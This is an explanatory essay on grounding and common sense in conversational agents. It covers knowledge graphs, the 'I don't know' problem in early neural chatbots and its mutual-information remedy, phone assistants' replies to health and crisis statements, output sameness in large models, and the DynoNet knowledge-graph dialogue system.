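# Grounding and common sense in conversational agents, and what knowledge graphs and continual learning add

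## What grounding, common sense and knowledge graphs are

A conversational agent is a computer program that converses with a person in ordinary language, by text or by voice. Examples include ELIZA, a pattern-matching program from MIT in the 1960s; phone assistants such as Apple's Siri; and present-day chatbots built on large language models. Some agents carry out tasks, such as booking a table, and others only chat.

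Researchers have long complained that conversational agents lose track of what a conversation is about and lack the everyday knowledge that people take for granted. Mathur and Singh (2018), in *The Rapidly Changing Landscape of Conversational Agents*, made both complaints and collected five proposed remedies, including knowledge graphs, which store facts as a network, and continual learning, which trains a model on new material over time while keeping its earlier abilities. Whether such remedies work depends on what exactly the agents lack, and the usual word for it, "grounding", has more than one meaning.

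### Two kinds of grounding

Suppose someone in a town with a public library and a university library asks an agent whether the library is open on Monday. The person means the public library, but the agent looks up the university library and replies, correctly, that it opens at eight. Neither notices the misunderstanding. This is a failure of *conversational grounding*, the work speakers do to establish that they have understood each other.

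Now suppose that the agent first asks which library the person means, gets the answer, and then replies that the public library opens at nine, although it closes on Mondays. The agent has understood the question, but its reply is false because it gave an opening time without consulting a timetable. This is a failure of *knowledge grounding*, which means basing a reply on information in a source the system can consult. *Bridging Information Gaps in Dialogues With Grounded Exchanges Using Knowledge Graphs* (2024) uses both terms, but many papers use only "grounding", so the reader has to work out which kind is meant.

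The conversational sense of grounding comes from psychology. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, discuss a recorded exchange in which Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. Barbara replies "have a car?", Alan says "yeah", and then she says "no". On their account, Alan had not managed to ask his question when he finished uttering it, because Barbara had not yet understood him. Every contribution to a conversation has a presentation phase, in which one person says something, and an acceptance phase, in which the other gives evidence of having understood it. That evidence may be a nod, an "uh huh", continued attention, or a next turn that fits. People move on when both believe that the listener has understood well enough for the purpose at hand, a threshold that Clark and Brennan call the grounding criterion.

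They add that people try to minimise their combined effort, so a speaker often offers a rough phrase and lets the listener help to fix it. It is therefore normal for people to send a chatbot a short, vague request and expect it to ask about anything unclear.

In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) labelled the turns in two sets of logs of people talking to OpenAI models, and in a third set in which a person played the assistant. The models asked for clarification in 2% of their turns and their users in 6%, but the human assistants also did so in only 2% of turns. The models differed more from the human assistants in two other ways. Users asked 15.6 times as many follow-up questions as the models did, but only 1.7 times as many as the human assistants did. The models also gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of their turns, compared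 with 5% for the human assistants. One misunderstanding was often followed by another. A user's message had a 12% chance of being a correction or restatement at the start of a conversation, and a 30% chance right after another correction or restatement.

Assistants have since begun to ask more questions, which can make users trust their answers too readily. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 people everyday decisions to make with an assistant, such as choosing a smart lock that someone could install within a week. The half who first answered two clarifying questions felt better understood and more satisfied, but they spent less time checking the answers and accepted more of them unchanged, including answers with planted mistakes. They accepted mistakes more often on topics that the questions had covered than on other topics. An assistant could meet a user's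 wish for professional installation but miss the one-week deadline, and still seem more trustworthy because it had asked. Clark and Brennan's criterion concerns only understanding, but these participants seem to have taken being understood as a sign that the answer was right.

The problem also arises in the many agents that now have a *conversation memory*, a store outside the model that keeps what was said in past conversations. In *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) built pairs of long histories in which an agent proposes a standing arrangement, such as declining all sales pitches. In one history the user accepts, and in the other the user ignores the proposal and moves on. When a pitch arrives weeks later, the agent should decline it in the first case and ask in the second, and it gets credit only if it does both. Across four models and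 six memory conditions, no combination got more than 23% of the pairs right. Giving the agents the full transcript barely helped, but adding a note of whether the user had accepted raised one model's score from 9% to 34%. The result shows that a record of what someone mentioned differs from a record of what both sides agreed, though the models tested were small, cheap versions and larger ones may do better.

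Knowledge grounding leaves all this aside. *Grounding 'Grounding' in NLP* (Chandu, Bisk and Black, 2021) calls it static grounding, where a person asks for the weather, the agent queries a database, and everyone assumes that the database is right and the question was clear. In dynamic grounding, the agent and the person clarify and confirm in a loop before the agent sends any query. Most research in 2021 assumed the static kind, and the paper argued that the field should prioritize the dynamic kind. An agent in the library example needs both the loop to find the right building and the database to find its hours.

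A separate debate concerns symbol grounding, or how a machine's internal symbols could mean anything without a human interpreter. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) distinguishes it from both kinds of grounding above. A program can look up opening hours correctly however that debate is resolved.

### Common sense

In artificial intelligence, *common sense* means the everyday background knowledge that speakers assume and seldom state, together with the ability to apply it. In *ConceptNet*, Liu and Singh (2004) give two examples: a lemon is sour, and to open a door you must usually first turn the doorknob. Because everyone has this knowledge, people leave it out of what they write, which makes it hard for a program to learn from text. Most of it is also usually, but not always, true. Falling off a bicycle may not hurt, and some people are glad to lose a job they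 disliked.

Applying common sense knowledge is a further step beyond having it. *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the field as it stood in 2014, gives the example of someone who sticks a pin in a carrot, pulls the pin out, and reports that "it had a hole". Grammatically, "it" could be the pin, but a reader who knows that pins leave holes in carrots understands that "it" is the carrot.

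Common sense also reduces the need for clarifying questions. Chandu and colleagues give the example of a person who feels cold and asks an agent for a blue coat. The agent should bring a warm coat, not a formal one, without asking which coat the person meant.

### Knowledge graphs

The tutorial *Knowledge Graphs* (2020) defines a knowledge graph as a network of data used to store and pass on knowledge about the world. Each node represents a thing, and each edge links things to show how they are related. According to *Knowledge Graph for NLG in the context of conversational agents* (Ghanem, Atmani and Cruz, 2023), the current use of the term dates back to 2012, when Google announced its own Knowledge Graph.

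One fact in such a graph is a *triple*: a thing, a relation and another thing. Here is a graph of six triples, put together from examples in the 2014 review, in Liu and Singh, and in Speer, Chin and Havasi (2017), in *ConceptNet 5.5*:

- (Lassie, instance of, dog)
- (dog, subset of, mammal)
- (mammal, has property, furry)
- (dog, has a, tail)
- (dog, is a, pet)
- (dog, disjoint from, cat)

To find out whether Lassie is furry, a program finds the node labeled "Lassie" and follows the "instance of" link to "dog", the "subset of" link to "mammal" and the "has property" link to "furry". No triple in the list links Lassie directly to fur, so the program also needs a rule that the members of a category inherit its properties. The rule needs exceptions, such as penguins, which are birds but can't fly. If someone asks whether Lassie is hungry, the program finds no path and can report only that.

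Chatbots often use a graph more crudely, by matching words in the user's message to nodes, collecting the triples one link away, and giving them all to the model that writes the reply. A message about Lassie would then retrieve only the fact that she is a dog, and finding that she has a tail would take a second step. The results depend heavily on how the graph labels its nodes. In ConceptNet, "driving" and "drive" are separate nodes, so a program linking cars to licences has to pass through (car, UsedFor, driving), (driving, FormOf, drive) and (drive, HasPrerequisite, have license). If the middle triple were missing, the path would break because the two nodes use different forms of the same verb.

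ConceptNet holds everyday knowledge. Its nodes are ordinary words and phrases, and it was shaped largely by a project in which volunteers filled in blanks such as "A knife is used for ...". In the 2004 version, the nodes near waking up in the morning include an alarm clock, drinking coffee and checking e-mail. Freebase and Wikidata mainly hold facts about particular people, places, films and companies. Metaweb opened Freebase to the public in 2007, and Google later bought Metaweb and used the data in its own knowledge graph. Freebase went offline in 2016. Its successor, Wikidata, is a collaborative project of the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, and held about 1.65 billion statements in early 2025.

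The difference matters when a user writes something like "My flight leaves at six tomorrow morning." A graph of named facts could supply the location of the airline's headquarters, while a graph of everyday knowledge could supply the idea of going to bed early, which is closer to what a friend would mention.

### How a model turns a message into a reply

A neural dialogue model is a large network of adjustable numbers, called weights, and it writes one word or piece of a word at a time. It first converts the message into *embeddings*, lists of numbers in which similar words have similar lists. From these it calculates a probability for every item in its vocabulary as the opening of the reply. Suppose that, for the question about the library, "Yes" gets 0.6 and "No" gets 0.3, with the remaining 0.1 spread over everything else. The program picks one, perhaps "Yes", appends it to the text so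 far, and repeats the calculation for the next word. It stops when it picks a special marker that means the reply is over. If the reply consists of the words w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on, its probability is a product:

P(reply | message) = P(w₁ | message) × P(w₂ | message, w₁) × P(w₃ | message, w₁, w₂) × …

During training, the model predicts the next word in a huge body of text, and the training program adjusts the model's weights so that the word that actually came next becomes more probable in that context. Nothing in this procedure checks whether "Yes" is true of the library. Mathur and Singh saw this as a basic limit of the early models, because people talk to exchange information over many turns, and predicting the next stretch of text is a different goal. This training goal also favours vague sentences that suit almost any message.

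Ni, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Deep Learning Based Dialogue Systems*, write the process of replying as a function, R = φ(U), where U is the user's message and R is the reply. Systems that consult an outside source add a second input, K, which gives R = φ(U, K). The formula helps separate three places where knowledge can enter.

*Parametric knowledge* is what the model stored in its weights during training, so it is part of φ. A model may have learned the library's hours from old web pages. If the library starts closing on Mondays, the weights do not change.

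*Retrieval* fills in K. Before the model replies, a program looks up relevant passages or triples and adds them to the input. Triples usually need converting into a line of text first, a step Ghanem and colleagues call linearisation, which can lose some of the graph's structure. When the timetable changes, someone edits it and the next reply can use the new version, with no retraining. The weak point is the lookup, because a search that returns the wrong library's page gives the model the wrong source.

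Further training on new material, such as transcripts about the new hours, changes φ itself. The model uses the same weights for everything else it does, so adjusting them for one purpose can damage its performance on others, an effect called *catastrophic forgetting*. *Continual learning* methods train a model on new tasks or data over time while keeping what it already learned.

### The diagnosis of 2018

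Mathur and Singh wrote at a point when networks that generate their own replies were about three years old. Conversational agents, in their words, "lack a sense of context and a grounding in common sense" that people have. The symptom they pointed to was that commercial agents so often fall back on canned replies or show a page of web search results. They then described five ways to supply what was missing:

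- He and colleagues' DynoNet treats the state of a dialogue as a knowledge graph and updates it as two speakers, each with a private list of items, look for the one item they share.
- Lee trains a conversation model on several tasks in sequence with a continual learning method, so that it keeps the earlier ones.
- Ghazvininejad and colleagues retrieve facts as plain text, from sources such as Foursquare and Wikipedia, and feed them to the model along with the conversation.
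- Young and colleagues do something similar with triples from a commonsense knowledge base.
- Long and colleagues take their outside knowledge from a search engine, for customer service conversations.

Long and colleagues' system got an average human rating of 3.3919 out of 5, against 3.3638 for the model without the search results. Mathur and Singh concluded that the system gives more informative replies, but a difference of 0.03 is weak support for that conclusion. They also reported that noisy search results made replies worse.

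Only Young and colleagues' proposal adds common sense as Liu and Singh use the term. The text facts and the search engine support knowledge grounding. DynoNet comes closest to conversational grounding because it tracks what the two speakers have told each other. Lee's method adds no store of facts. The survey's phrase "a grounding in common sense" covers several different gaps, and a remedy for one may not address the others.

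Another weakness of the diagnosis is that Mathur and Singh took commercial assistants' canned replies as a sign of what neural models lack. They wrote that neural models power most of these assistants, but in 2018 an assistant such as Siri typically used neural networks to recognise speech, while its developers had written much of what it said. Ni and colleagues describe rule-based systems, in which developers set the course of the dialogue in advance, as popular in earlier industry products. They treat generative models, which compose replies that may appear nowhere in their training data, as a separate type.

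Scripted assistants and generative models produce canned replies for different reasons. When a message matches none of its rules, a scripted assistant gives a *scripted fallback*, such as an apology or a list of web links. A generative model gives a *generic reply*, such as "I don't know", because those words are probable after almost any message. Developers can get rid of a scripted fallback by writing a rule for the message that triggered it, but a generic reply goes away only when the model's probabilities change.

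## Why early neural chatbots answered "I don't know"

Two Google researchers, Vinyals and Le (2015), presented one of the first neural chatbots in *A Neural Conversational Model*. Earlier chatbots mostly relied on hand-written rules. Vinyals and Le instead borrowed a technique that had worked well for machine translation, in which one network reads a sentence word by word, compresses it into a list of numbers, and writes another sentence from those numbers. For a chatbot, they replaced the original sentence with the message and the translation with the reply.

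In "A Neural Conversational Model" (2015), Vinyals and Le trained one model on chats from an IT helpdesk and another on 62 million sentences of film subtitles. Subtitle files don't record who is speaking, so they treated every line as a reply to the line before it.

The helpdesk model could guide a user with a broken remote connection to a working login. The subtitle model correctly answered that a cat has a tail and can't fly, but it also answered that a spider has three legs and that ten minus two is seventy-two. When asked about its job in two different ways, it answered lawyer to one question and doctor to the other. It replied "i don't know" when asked what emotions are for, and gave several similar replies to a long series of questions about morality.

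Vinyals and Le counted some of these answers as simple common sense reasoning, and were surprised that a model with no separate store of knowledge could produce them. But they also wrote that they were "optimizing the wrong objective function" by training the model to predict the next line, an objection that Mathur and Singh repeated three years later.

### Why the most probable reply is a vague one

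In *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) trained a similar model on film subtitles and listed the replies it rated most probable. For "What is your name?", the top three were "I don't know", "I don't know!" and "I don't know, sir". "My name is Robert" ranked much lower. For "How old are you?", "I don't know" ranked above "Twenty-five".

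"I don't know" was common in their training data, appearing in 0.45% of sentences, but four stock sentences, two of them beginning with that phrase, made up 32% of the model's replies. The model was therefore not simply repeating phrases as often as they appeared in the data.

Suppose a thousand people receive the message "What are you doing tonight?" Fifty reply "I don't know." The other 950 describe their plans, but the plans and wording vary so much that no specific reply appears more than five times. During training, the loss for each real reply is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave that reply. The total loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the proportions in the data, so a well-trained model gives "I don't know" a probability of 5% and each specific reply at most 0.5%. "I don't know" is therefore the most probable single reply, even though 95% of people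 said something specific.

The next message might be "What did you think of the film?" All the specific replies are different, but "I don't know" again has a probability of a few percent. A program that always outputs the most probable reply will answer both questions the same way. Short replies also have an advantage, because each extra word multiplies the reply's probability by a number below one.

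In this example the model accurately represents what people say, and the problem comes from choosing the single most probable reply. One of Li and colleagues' comparisons supports this. Their standard program kept 200 candidate replies while it searched for the most probable one. A simpler program, which took the most probable word at each step, often missed the most probable reply, but its output was more varied and slightly closer to what people had written.

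Li and colleagues offered this as a partial explanation. It accounts well for the replies they reported, which were reasonable for simple messages such as "How are you doing?" but became vague as the messages grew more complicated and the possible answers more varied.

### A score that penalises all-purpose replies

Their remedy was to ask how much more probable a reply becomes once the message is known. Call the message S, for source, and the reply T, for target. The *mutual information* between them is

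log [ p(S, T) / (p(S) × p(T)) ]

where p(S, T) is the probability of the message and the reply occurring together. If they had nothing to do with each other, p(S, T) would equal p(S) × p(T), the fraction would be 1 and its logarithm 0. Because p(S, T) = p(T|S) × p(S), the p(S) cancels, which leaves

log p(T|S) − log p(T)

Here p(T|S) is the probability of the reply given the message, and p(T) is its probability when the message is unknown. Li and colleagues added a weight, λ, to set the strength of the penalty:

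score = log p(T|S) − λ log p(T)

With invented numbers and λ = 0.5, two possible replies to "What are you doing tonight?" compare like this:

| Reply | Log probability given the message | Log probability without it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| I don't know. | −4 | −5 | −4 + 2.5 = −1.5 |
| I'm taking my sister to the cinema. | −6 | −12 | −6 + 6 = 0 |

On probability alone, the vague reply scores higher, at −4 against −6 for the specific one. With the penalty, the specific reply scores higher, at 0 against −1.5. If these are natural logarithms, the message made "I don't know" about 2.7 times as probable as it was before, and the cinema reply about 400 times as probable. With these numbers, the vague reply still scores higher if the weight λ is below about 0.29.

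The two-way variant comes from Bayes' theorem, which in this case gives log p(T) = log p(T|S) + log p(S) − log p(S|T). Putting that into the score, and dropping the term in p(S) because it is the same for every reply, gives

score = (1 − λ) log p(T|S) + λ log p(S|T)

The new quantity, p(S|T), is the probability of the message given the reply. A reader could make a fair guess at the question from the cinema reply, but not from "I don't know". If the message has a log probability of −10, then log p(S|T) is −9 for the vague reply and −4 for the specific one. The vague reply scores −6.5 and the specific one −5, so the specific reply is ahead by 1.5, as before.

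The two versions are mathematically equivalent but behave differently in practice. Subtracting log p(T) penalises every ordinary, fluent sentence along with the dull ones, and it sometimes pushed the program into ungrammatical output. Li and colleagues therefore applied the penalty only to the first few words, which largely determine the rest of the sentence. The two-way version needs a complete reply before it can calculate p(S|T). So the program wrote a long list of candidates in the usual way, and a second model, trained with messages and replies swapped, helped to reorder them. This could promote an interesting reply only if the list already contained one. Both versions changed how the program chose a reply, not how the original model was trained.

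### What the new score improved

Li and colleagues tested the method on 23 million Twitter exchanges and roughly 60 to 70 million lines of subtitles. They measured it with BLEU, a score out of 100 for how many short word sequences a reply shares with replies people wrote. On Twitter, the ordinary model got 4.31, the first version of the new score 4.86 and the two-way version 5.22. On film dialogue, the first version raised BLEU from 1.28 to 1.74, a gain of 36%. The two-way version reached only 1.44, a gain of 12.5%, though the paper reports it as 28.2%. Li and colleagues thought the candidate lists for films were already so dull that reordering them could do little.

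All of these scores are low, as expected when a good reply need not resemble the one a person happened to write. The Twitter test also favoured the method somewhat, because the test's creators chose exchanges partly for being interesting, so that dull replies would score lower.

Human judges compared pairs of replies to 1,000 Twitter messages and preferred the two-way version to the ordinary model by an average margin of 0.11. The margin is small, and the judges were told to prefer the more specific reply, so the result is better evidence of specificity than of general preference. Other judges rated the two-way version's overall quality at 3.84 out of 5, but they didn't rate the ordinary model, so that score can't show which was better.

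The method makes replies less dull but adds no knowledge. Every probability in the score comes from models trained on the same conversations, and none depends on anything outside them. With the new score, replies to "How old are you?" included "Twenty-eight", "Five" and "Long", and replies to "What is your name?" included "Peter" and "Blue!" If a model has never seen the library's timetable, "It opens at nine" could easily outscore "I don't know", even though only "I don't know" would be true. Adding facts to the model's input is a separate remedy. Li and colleagues listed grounding and the agent's personality among the topics they left for later.

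### Scripted fallbacks in phone assistants

Phone assistants of the same period gave a very similar answer but produced it in a different way. Eleni Linos, a doctor at the University of California, San Francisco, tried telling Siri "I was raped". According to UCSF (2016), Siri replied that it didn't know what she meant by that, which prompted her and her colleagues to run a proper study.

In *Smartphone-Based Conversational Agents and Responses to Questions About Mental Health*, Miner, Milstein and colleagues (2016) put nine statements and questions about health and violence to 77 assistants on 68 phones. Every assistant could repeat the words exactly, but the replies varied from company to company. In response to "I want to commit suicide", Siri and Google Now gave the number of a prevention helpline, while Microsoft's Cortana ran a web search. In response to "I was raped", Cortana gave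 a helpline number and Siri did not. Samsung's S Voice had several replies to "My head hurts", including "It's on your shoulders." This unevenness is what one would expect if each company's developers had written their replies one statement at a time.

Developers had more than two years to add rules before Kocaballi, Quiroz and colleagues (2020), in *Responses of Conversational Agents to Health and Lifestyle Prompts*, repeated the nine statements in June 2018. The table gives the number of assistants, out of the same four on phones, that referred the user to suitable help:

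| Statement | Miner and colleagues, January 2016 | Kocaballi and colleagues, June 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| I was raped | 1 | 3 |
| I am being abused | 0 | 2 |
| I was beaten up by my husband | 0 | 2 |
| I am having a heart attack | 1 | 3 |
| I am depressed | 0 | 1 |
| I want to commit suicide | 2 | 2 |

Kocaballi and colleagues also reworded the statements, this time testing eight assistants, some of them on smart speakers and a laptop. Seven of the eight gave a suitable reply to "I was raped", but only four did to "Someone raped me". Across all the statements, 55% of replies to the original wording were suitable, compared with 38% of replies to the new wording. Of the 40 suitable replies that Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant gave to dangerous situations, 36 showed no sign of a web search and looked like text developers had written in advance. A matching rule could also do harm. When the researchers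 said "I eat a lot of fast food", Siri gave directions to the nearest fast food restaurants.

Some chatbots still give fixed replies in the era of large language models. *Chatbots’ Empathetic Conversations and Responses* (Chin, Baek and colleagues, 2025) found that Alexa answered 15 of 17 messages about low mood with search results, and Siri did so for 20 of 36. *The Goldilocks Zone* tested generative tools on 30 suicide-related queries. Google's Gemini gave a helpline number 29 times but wrote something supportive only six times, while GPT-4 wrote something supportive all 30 times and never gave a number. Gemini's near-uniform replies suggest a fixed safety message, which its developers may have preferred to a reply composed by the model.

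### The same specific answer for everyone

Today's large models have little trouble writing a reply specific to the message, but they are criticized for giving nearly everyone the same one. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests, 50 times each, and compared the embeddings of the replies on a scale where 1 means the same and values near 0 mean unrelated. On average, a model's 50 replies to the same request had a mean similarity above 0.8 for 79% of the requests. Replies from different models were almost as similar. Two models in Alibaba's Qwen family wrote an identical motto for a self-help page, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." When the request was for a metaphor about time, most replies compared time to a river.

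Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected to the baseline Jiang and colleagues had used. That baseline was the similarity of replies to unrelated requests, about 0.11, which any two texts on the same subject will exceed. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared replies to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them passed 0.8. Ordinary pairs of replies passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remained. The researchers also confirmed that models often describe time as a river, a metaphor that appeared in 80.5% of 750 replies from newer models, but time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried.

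Embeddings can mislead in single cases too. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) gives two replies explaining what a linear graph is, with an embedding similarity of 0.852. Their definitions contradict each other, and people rated their similarity 2 out of 5.

The most important comparison is with people, and it has become hard to make. Schaeffer and colleagues paid online workers to write replies, but dropped the results because they suspected that most of the workers had used a chatbot. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), a study of survey-takers who use chatbots to write their answers, had one usable comparison, on a question about how drone operators should handle people's data. The answers written by language models had an average similarity of 0.535, compared with 0.347 for those written by people. The model answers were also much longer, which may account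 for part of the gap.

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) avoided embeddings by asking 105 models for single words. It gave each model 96 requests such as "Name a tree", eight times each, and counted exact matches. "Oak" made up 95% of the tree answers. When Parikh dropped the instruction to reply in one word, oak still led 95% of the time. Asked to pick any word, the models picked "serendipity" 46% of the time. For 20 of the categories, Parikh could compare the models with published records of people's first answers, and the models' answers were more concentrated in 18. Among people, 31% said oak first. On average, the top answer made up 69% of the models' replies and 36% of the people's. The people were American undergraduates in about 2004, and a broader group would probably have given more varied answers.

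"Time is a river" is not a generic reply in the 2015 sense, because it would make no sense after most messages. The score that Li and colleagues devised would therefore not penalize it. That score favors replies that are improbable in general but very probable after the given message, as "Time is a river" is after a request for a metaphor about time.

### What researchers blame for the sameness

The 2015 explanation does not carry over directly. Parikh, like Jiang and colleagues, had the models sample words according to their probabilities instead of always taking the most likely one, and the answers still bunched together. So the probabilities themselves must have become concentrated. The top answers are also not simply common words. Parikh found that the top answer was the most common word in general use among the models' answers in only 14 of the 96 categories, and "serendipity" ranked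 113th by frequency among the 122 words the models picked.

Jiang and colleagues left the cause open. Since then, researchers have looked for it in the stages of training. In the first stage, *pretraining*, a model learns to predict text. Its developers then train it on example conversations (*supervised fine-tuning*), and usually then reward it for replies that people prefer or that pass an automated check.

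Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, attribute convergence in model outputs to pretraining. They fine-tuned a model that had only been pretrained on about a thousand examples, including 30 metaphors on unrelated subjects. When asked for metaphors about time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope, the model clearly favoured one image for every subject except hope, though none of these images had appeared in the fine-tuning. Adding a single example that used an image the model already favoured raised that image's share to between 48% and 92%. Adding a single example that compared time to a sandwich had no effect, and 48% of the metaphors about time still used a river. An implausible image for time took hold only after five to seven copies of the example.

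In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) attribute the loss of variety mainly to the fine-tuning data. They followed versions of Olmo 3, an open model whose developers publish a copy after each training stage. After fine-tuning on reasoning examples written by two other models, it had lost 62% of the variety in meaning that it had after pretraining. Further fine-tuning on material from more sources reduced the loss to 38%, but later stages increased it to 62% and 66% in the finished versions. Some of this loss was an improvement, because wrong answers also count as variety, and an AI judge almost always preferred the finished models' stories to those of the pretrained one.

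These two findings are compatible, since Fortier and colleagues mainly show which answer a model will give most often, and Karouzos and colleagues show how strongly its output concentrates on that answer. Parikh's data support both. In the larger of his Olmo models, the share of answers that matched the most popular one rose from 23% to 54% with supervised fine-tuning and barely changed afterwards. But in the pretrained models he tested, the popular answer already ranked first among the leading candidates in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. "Serendipity" may be an exception. The pretrained Olmo never produced it in 199 tries, but after supervised fine-tuning it was the most common answer, at 14%.

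Other papers attribute the sameness to rewards. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that replies become alike because training maximises the average reward. If one reply earns even slightly more than the rest, the best policy is to give it every time, which is the 2015 problem with reward in place of probability. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), people who rate replies tend to favour those that were already probable under the pretrained model, even when the alternatives are equally correct, so their ratings make those replies even more probable. The paper adds that some models vary more than the people they are meant to imitate.

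Rewards can't be the whole explanation, though. Karouzos and colleagues also examined versions of Olmo trained with rewards for checkable answers straight after pretraining, with no example conversations in between, and these kept 93% of the original variety. Rewards reduced variety more on tasks with one dominant method. On school maths problems, the reward stage alone removed 37% of the original variety from one of the fine-tuned versions.

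Users can recover some variety by changing the request. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings, such as telling the model that it is a poet who avoids clichés, and all of them spread the embeddings further apart. But the number of different ideas rose from about 3.3 to only 4 at best, which could have been chance. Parikh found that a new favourite answer replaced the old one. When he asked an earlier set of 44 models for an unusual fruit, 44% of the answers were "durian".

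## Finding a mutual friend: a graph that tracks what two speakers share

A reply can be specific and still ignore what the other person said two messages earlier. The first neural chatbots encoded the conversation as lists of numbers and kept no separate record of who had mentioned what. *Learning Symmetric Collaborative Dialogue Agents with Dynamic Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (He, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2017) keeps such a record in a knowledge graph and tests it on a game in which each player must find out what the other knows to win.

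### The MutualFriends game

Each of two players has a private list of five to twelve friends, and exactly one friend appears on both lists. The lists give three or four details about each friend, out of seven possible ones: name, school, major, employer, hobby, favourite time of day, and a preference for indoors or outdoors. The players chat until both select the shared friend or five minutes pass. If they guess wrong, they can try again, but only once every ten seconds.

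He and colleagues found players through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. They collected 11,157 dialogues, and players completed 9,041 of them. Most failures happened because someone left early. An average game lasted a minute and a half and had eleven messages of about five words each.

The players implied more than they typed. In one game, the first player said that most of her friends worked for Google, and the second asked whether she had anyone who went to Columbia. The question is literally about the first player's list, but it also suggests that the second player has friends from Columbia, probably ones who work at Google. The first player named Jessica and Josh, and both players soon selected Jessica.

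Many booking systems of the time stored a conversation as a form with fixed slots, such as cuisine and price range. Players often wrote phrases like "most of my friends" or "might be Kelly", which fit no slot in such a form. He and colleagues wanted a record that kept the structure of the lists but could also represent these loose remarks.

### Following "anyone went to columbia?" through the graph

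Their system is DynoNet, short for Dynamic Knowledge Graph Network. Suppose it is the first player, and its list includes Jessica, who studied computer science at Columbia, and Josh, who studied linguistics there. Both work at Google.

DynoNet builds a graph with a node for each friend on its list and each detail about them. The links form triples such as (friend 1, has school, Columbia) and (friend 1, has name, Jessica). Friends who went to Columbia all link to the same Columbia node. If the partner mentions Apple, which is not on DynoNet's list, the program adds a node for it. Each node also stores a few simple facts, including how many links it has. A detail with many links, like Google here, is often a good one to mention first.

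**Mention vectors.** When the partner types "anyone went to columbia?", a matching program connects the last word to the Columbia node. A neural network turns the whole message into a list of numbers, u. The node has its own list, M, which stores what the players have said about it so far, and the message updates it:

M(new) = λ × M(old) + (1 − λ) × u

The network calculates λ, a number between 0 and 1, from the old list and the message. If λ is 0.3, the node keeps 30% of what it had and takes 70% from the new message. For nodes the message doesn't mention, λ is 1 and nothing changes. The list u has one half for DynoNet's messages and one for its partner's. The program fills in only the speaker's half, so the node also stores who was speaking. A message like "No" names nothing, so the program applies it to the nodes from the previous message.

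So far, information from the question has reached only the Columbia node, but a useful answer would name Jessica or Josh. In the next step, called message passing, every node receives numbers from its neighbours, adjusted by weights that depend on the kind of link. If several neighbours send numbers, the node keeps the largest one in each position. After one round, information from the question has reached the nodes for friend 1 and friend 2. After the second, it has reached everything linked to them, including Jessica, Josh, Google and linguistics. DynoNet uses two rounds, which is the number of links between a school and the name of someone who went there.

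A second network writes the reply one word at a time. Before each word, it uses attention to score every node for relevance and feeds a weighted mixture of the nodes into its calculation. To choose the next word, it compares these scores with those of ordinary words. Suppose the only candidates after "I have" are the Jessica node, which scores 3, the Josh node, which scores 2, and the word "a", which scores 1. Their probabilities are proportional to e³, e² and e¹, or 67%, 24% and 9%. If the network picks the Jessica node, it copies her name into the reply.

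DynoNet represents each named entity only by its type and its place in the graph, so it can discuss people and companies that never came up in its training. He et al. reasoned that swapping one company for another should barely change a conversation.

### What the partners noticed

He and colleagues set up 200 new games and paired workers at random with another person, a bot with hand-written rules, StanoNet or DynoNet, without telling them which. The rule-based bot raised or lowered a weight for each friend as clues came in, and wrote its messages by filling in sentence templates. StanoNet is a version of DynoNet whose graph does not change during the game. Workers rated their partners from 1 to 5 after the game. At least five separate judges per player then read the dialogues alongside that player's list.

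| Partner | Games won | Cooperation, rated by partner | Cooperation, rated by judges | Correctness, rated by judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | 89% | 4.2 | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| Hand-written rules | 88% | 3.5 | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| StanoNet | 76% | 3.4 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| DynoNet | 87% | 3.8 | 3.9 | 4.1 |

The comparison with StanoNet is the best evidence for the changing graph, because the two systems are otherwise alike. In one example, a partner said that all her friends preferred mornings. DynoNet replied with a remark about its own morning friend, while StanoNet, in the same game, failed to follow up. Message passing also helped modestly. On held-out dialogues, DynoNet's prediction error was 2.26 with no rounds of message passing, 2.20 with one and 2.16 with two. With two rounds, DynoNet gave each word that people wrote roughly 10% more probability than with none.

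The rule-based bot won as many games as DynoNet, but did so by saying more. When each system played with a copy of itself, the rule-based bot mentioned an average of 9.9 details per game, compared with 5.2 for DynoNet and 6.1 for pairs of people. Its partners' main complaint was that it didn't listen. DynoNet won 96% of its games with itself, compared with 82% for pairs of people, though the human figure counts abandoned games. DynoNet also won less often per selection than people did (0.25 against 0.38), which suggests that it guessed more.

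The judges, who only read the dialogues, saw no difference in cooperation between DynoNet and the rules. Their comments focused on surface features, such as spelling mistakes or a greeting like "hiya". One worker who chatted with the rule-based bot gave it 2 out of 5 for human-likeness because it hadn't listened, while the judges of the same dialogue gave it an average of 4. This fits Clark and Brennan's account, in which a listener gives evidence of understanding to the person who needs it. Someone who is only reading the dialogue can easily miss that this evidence is absent.

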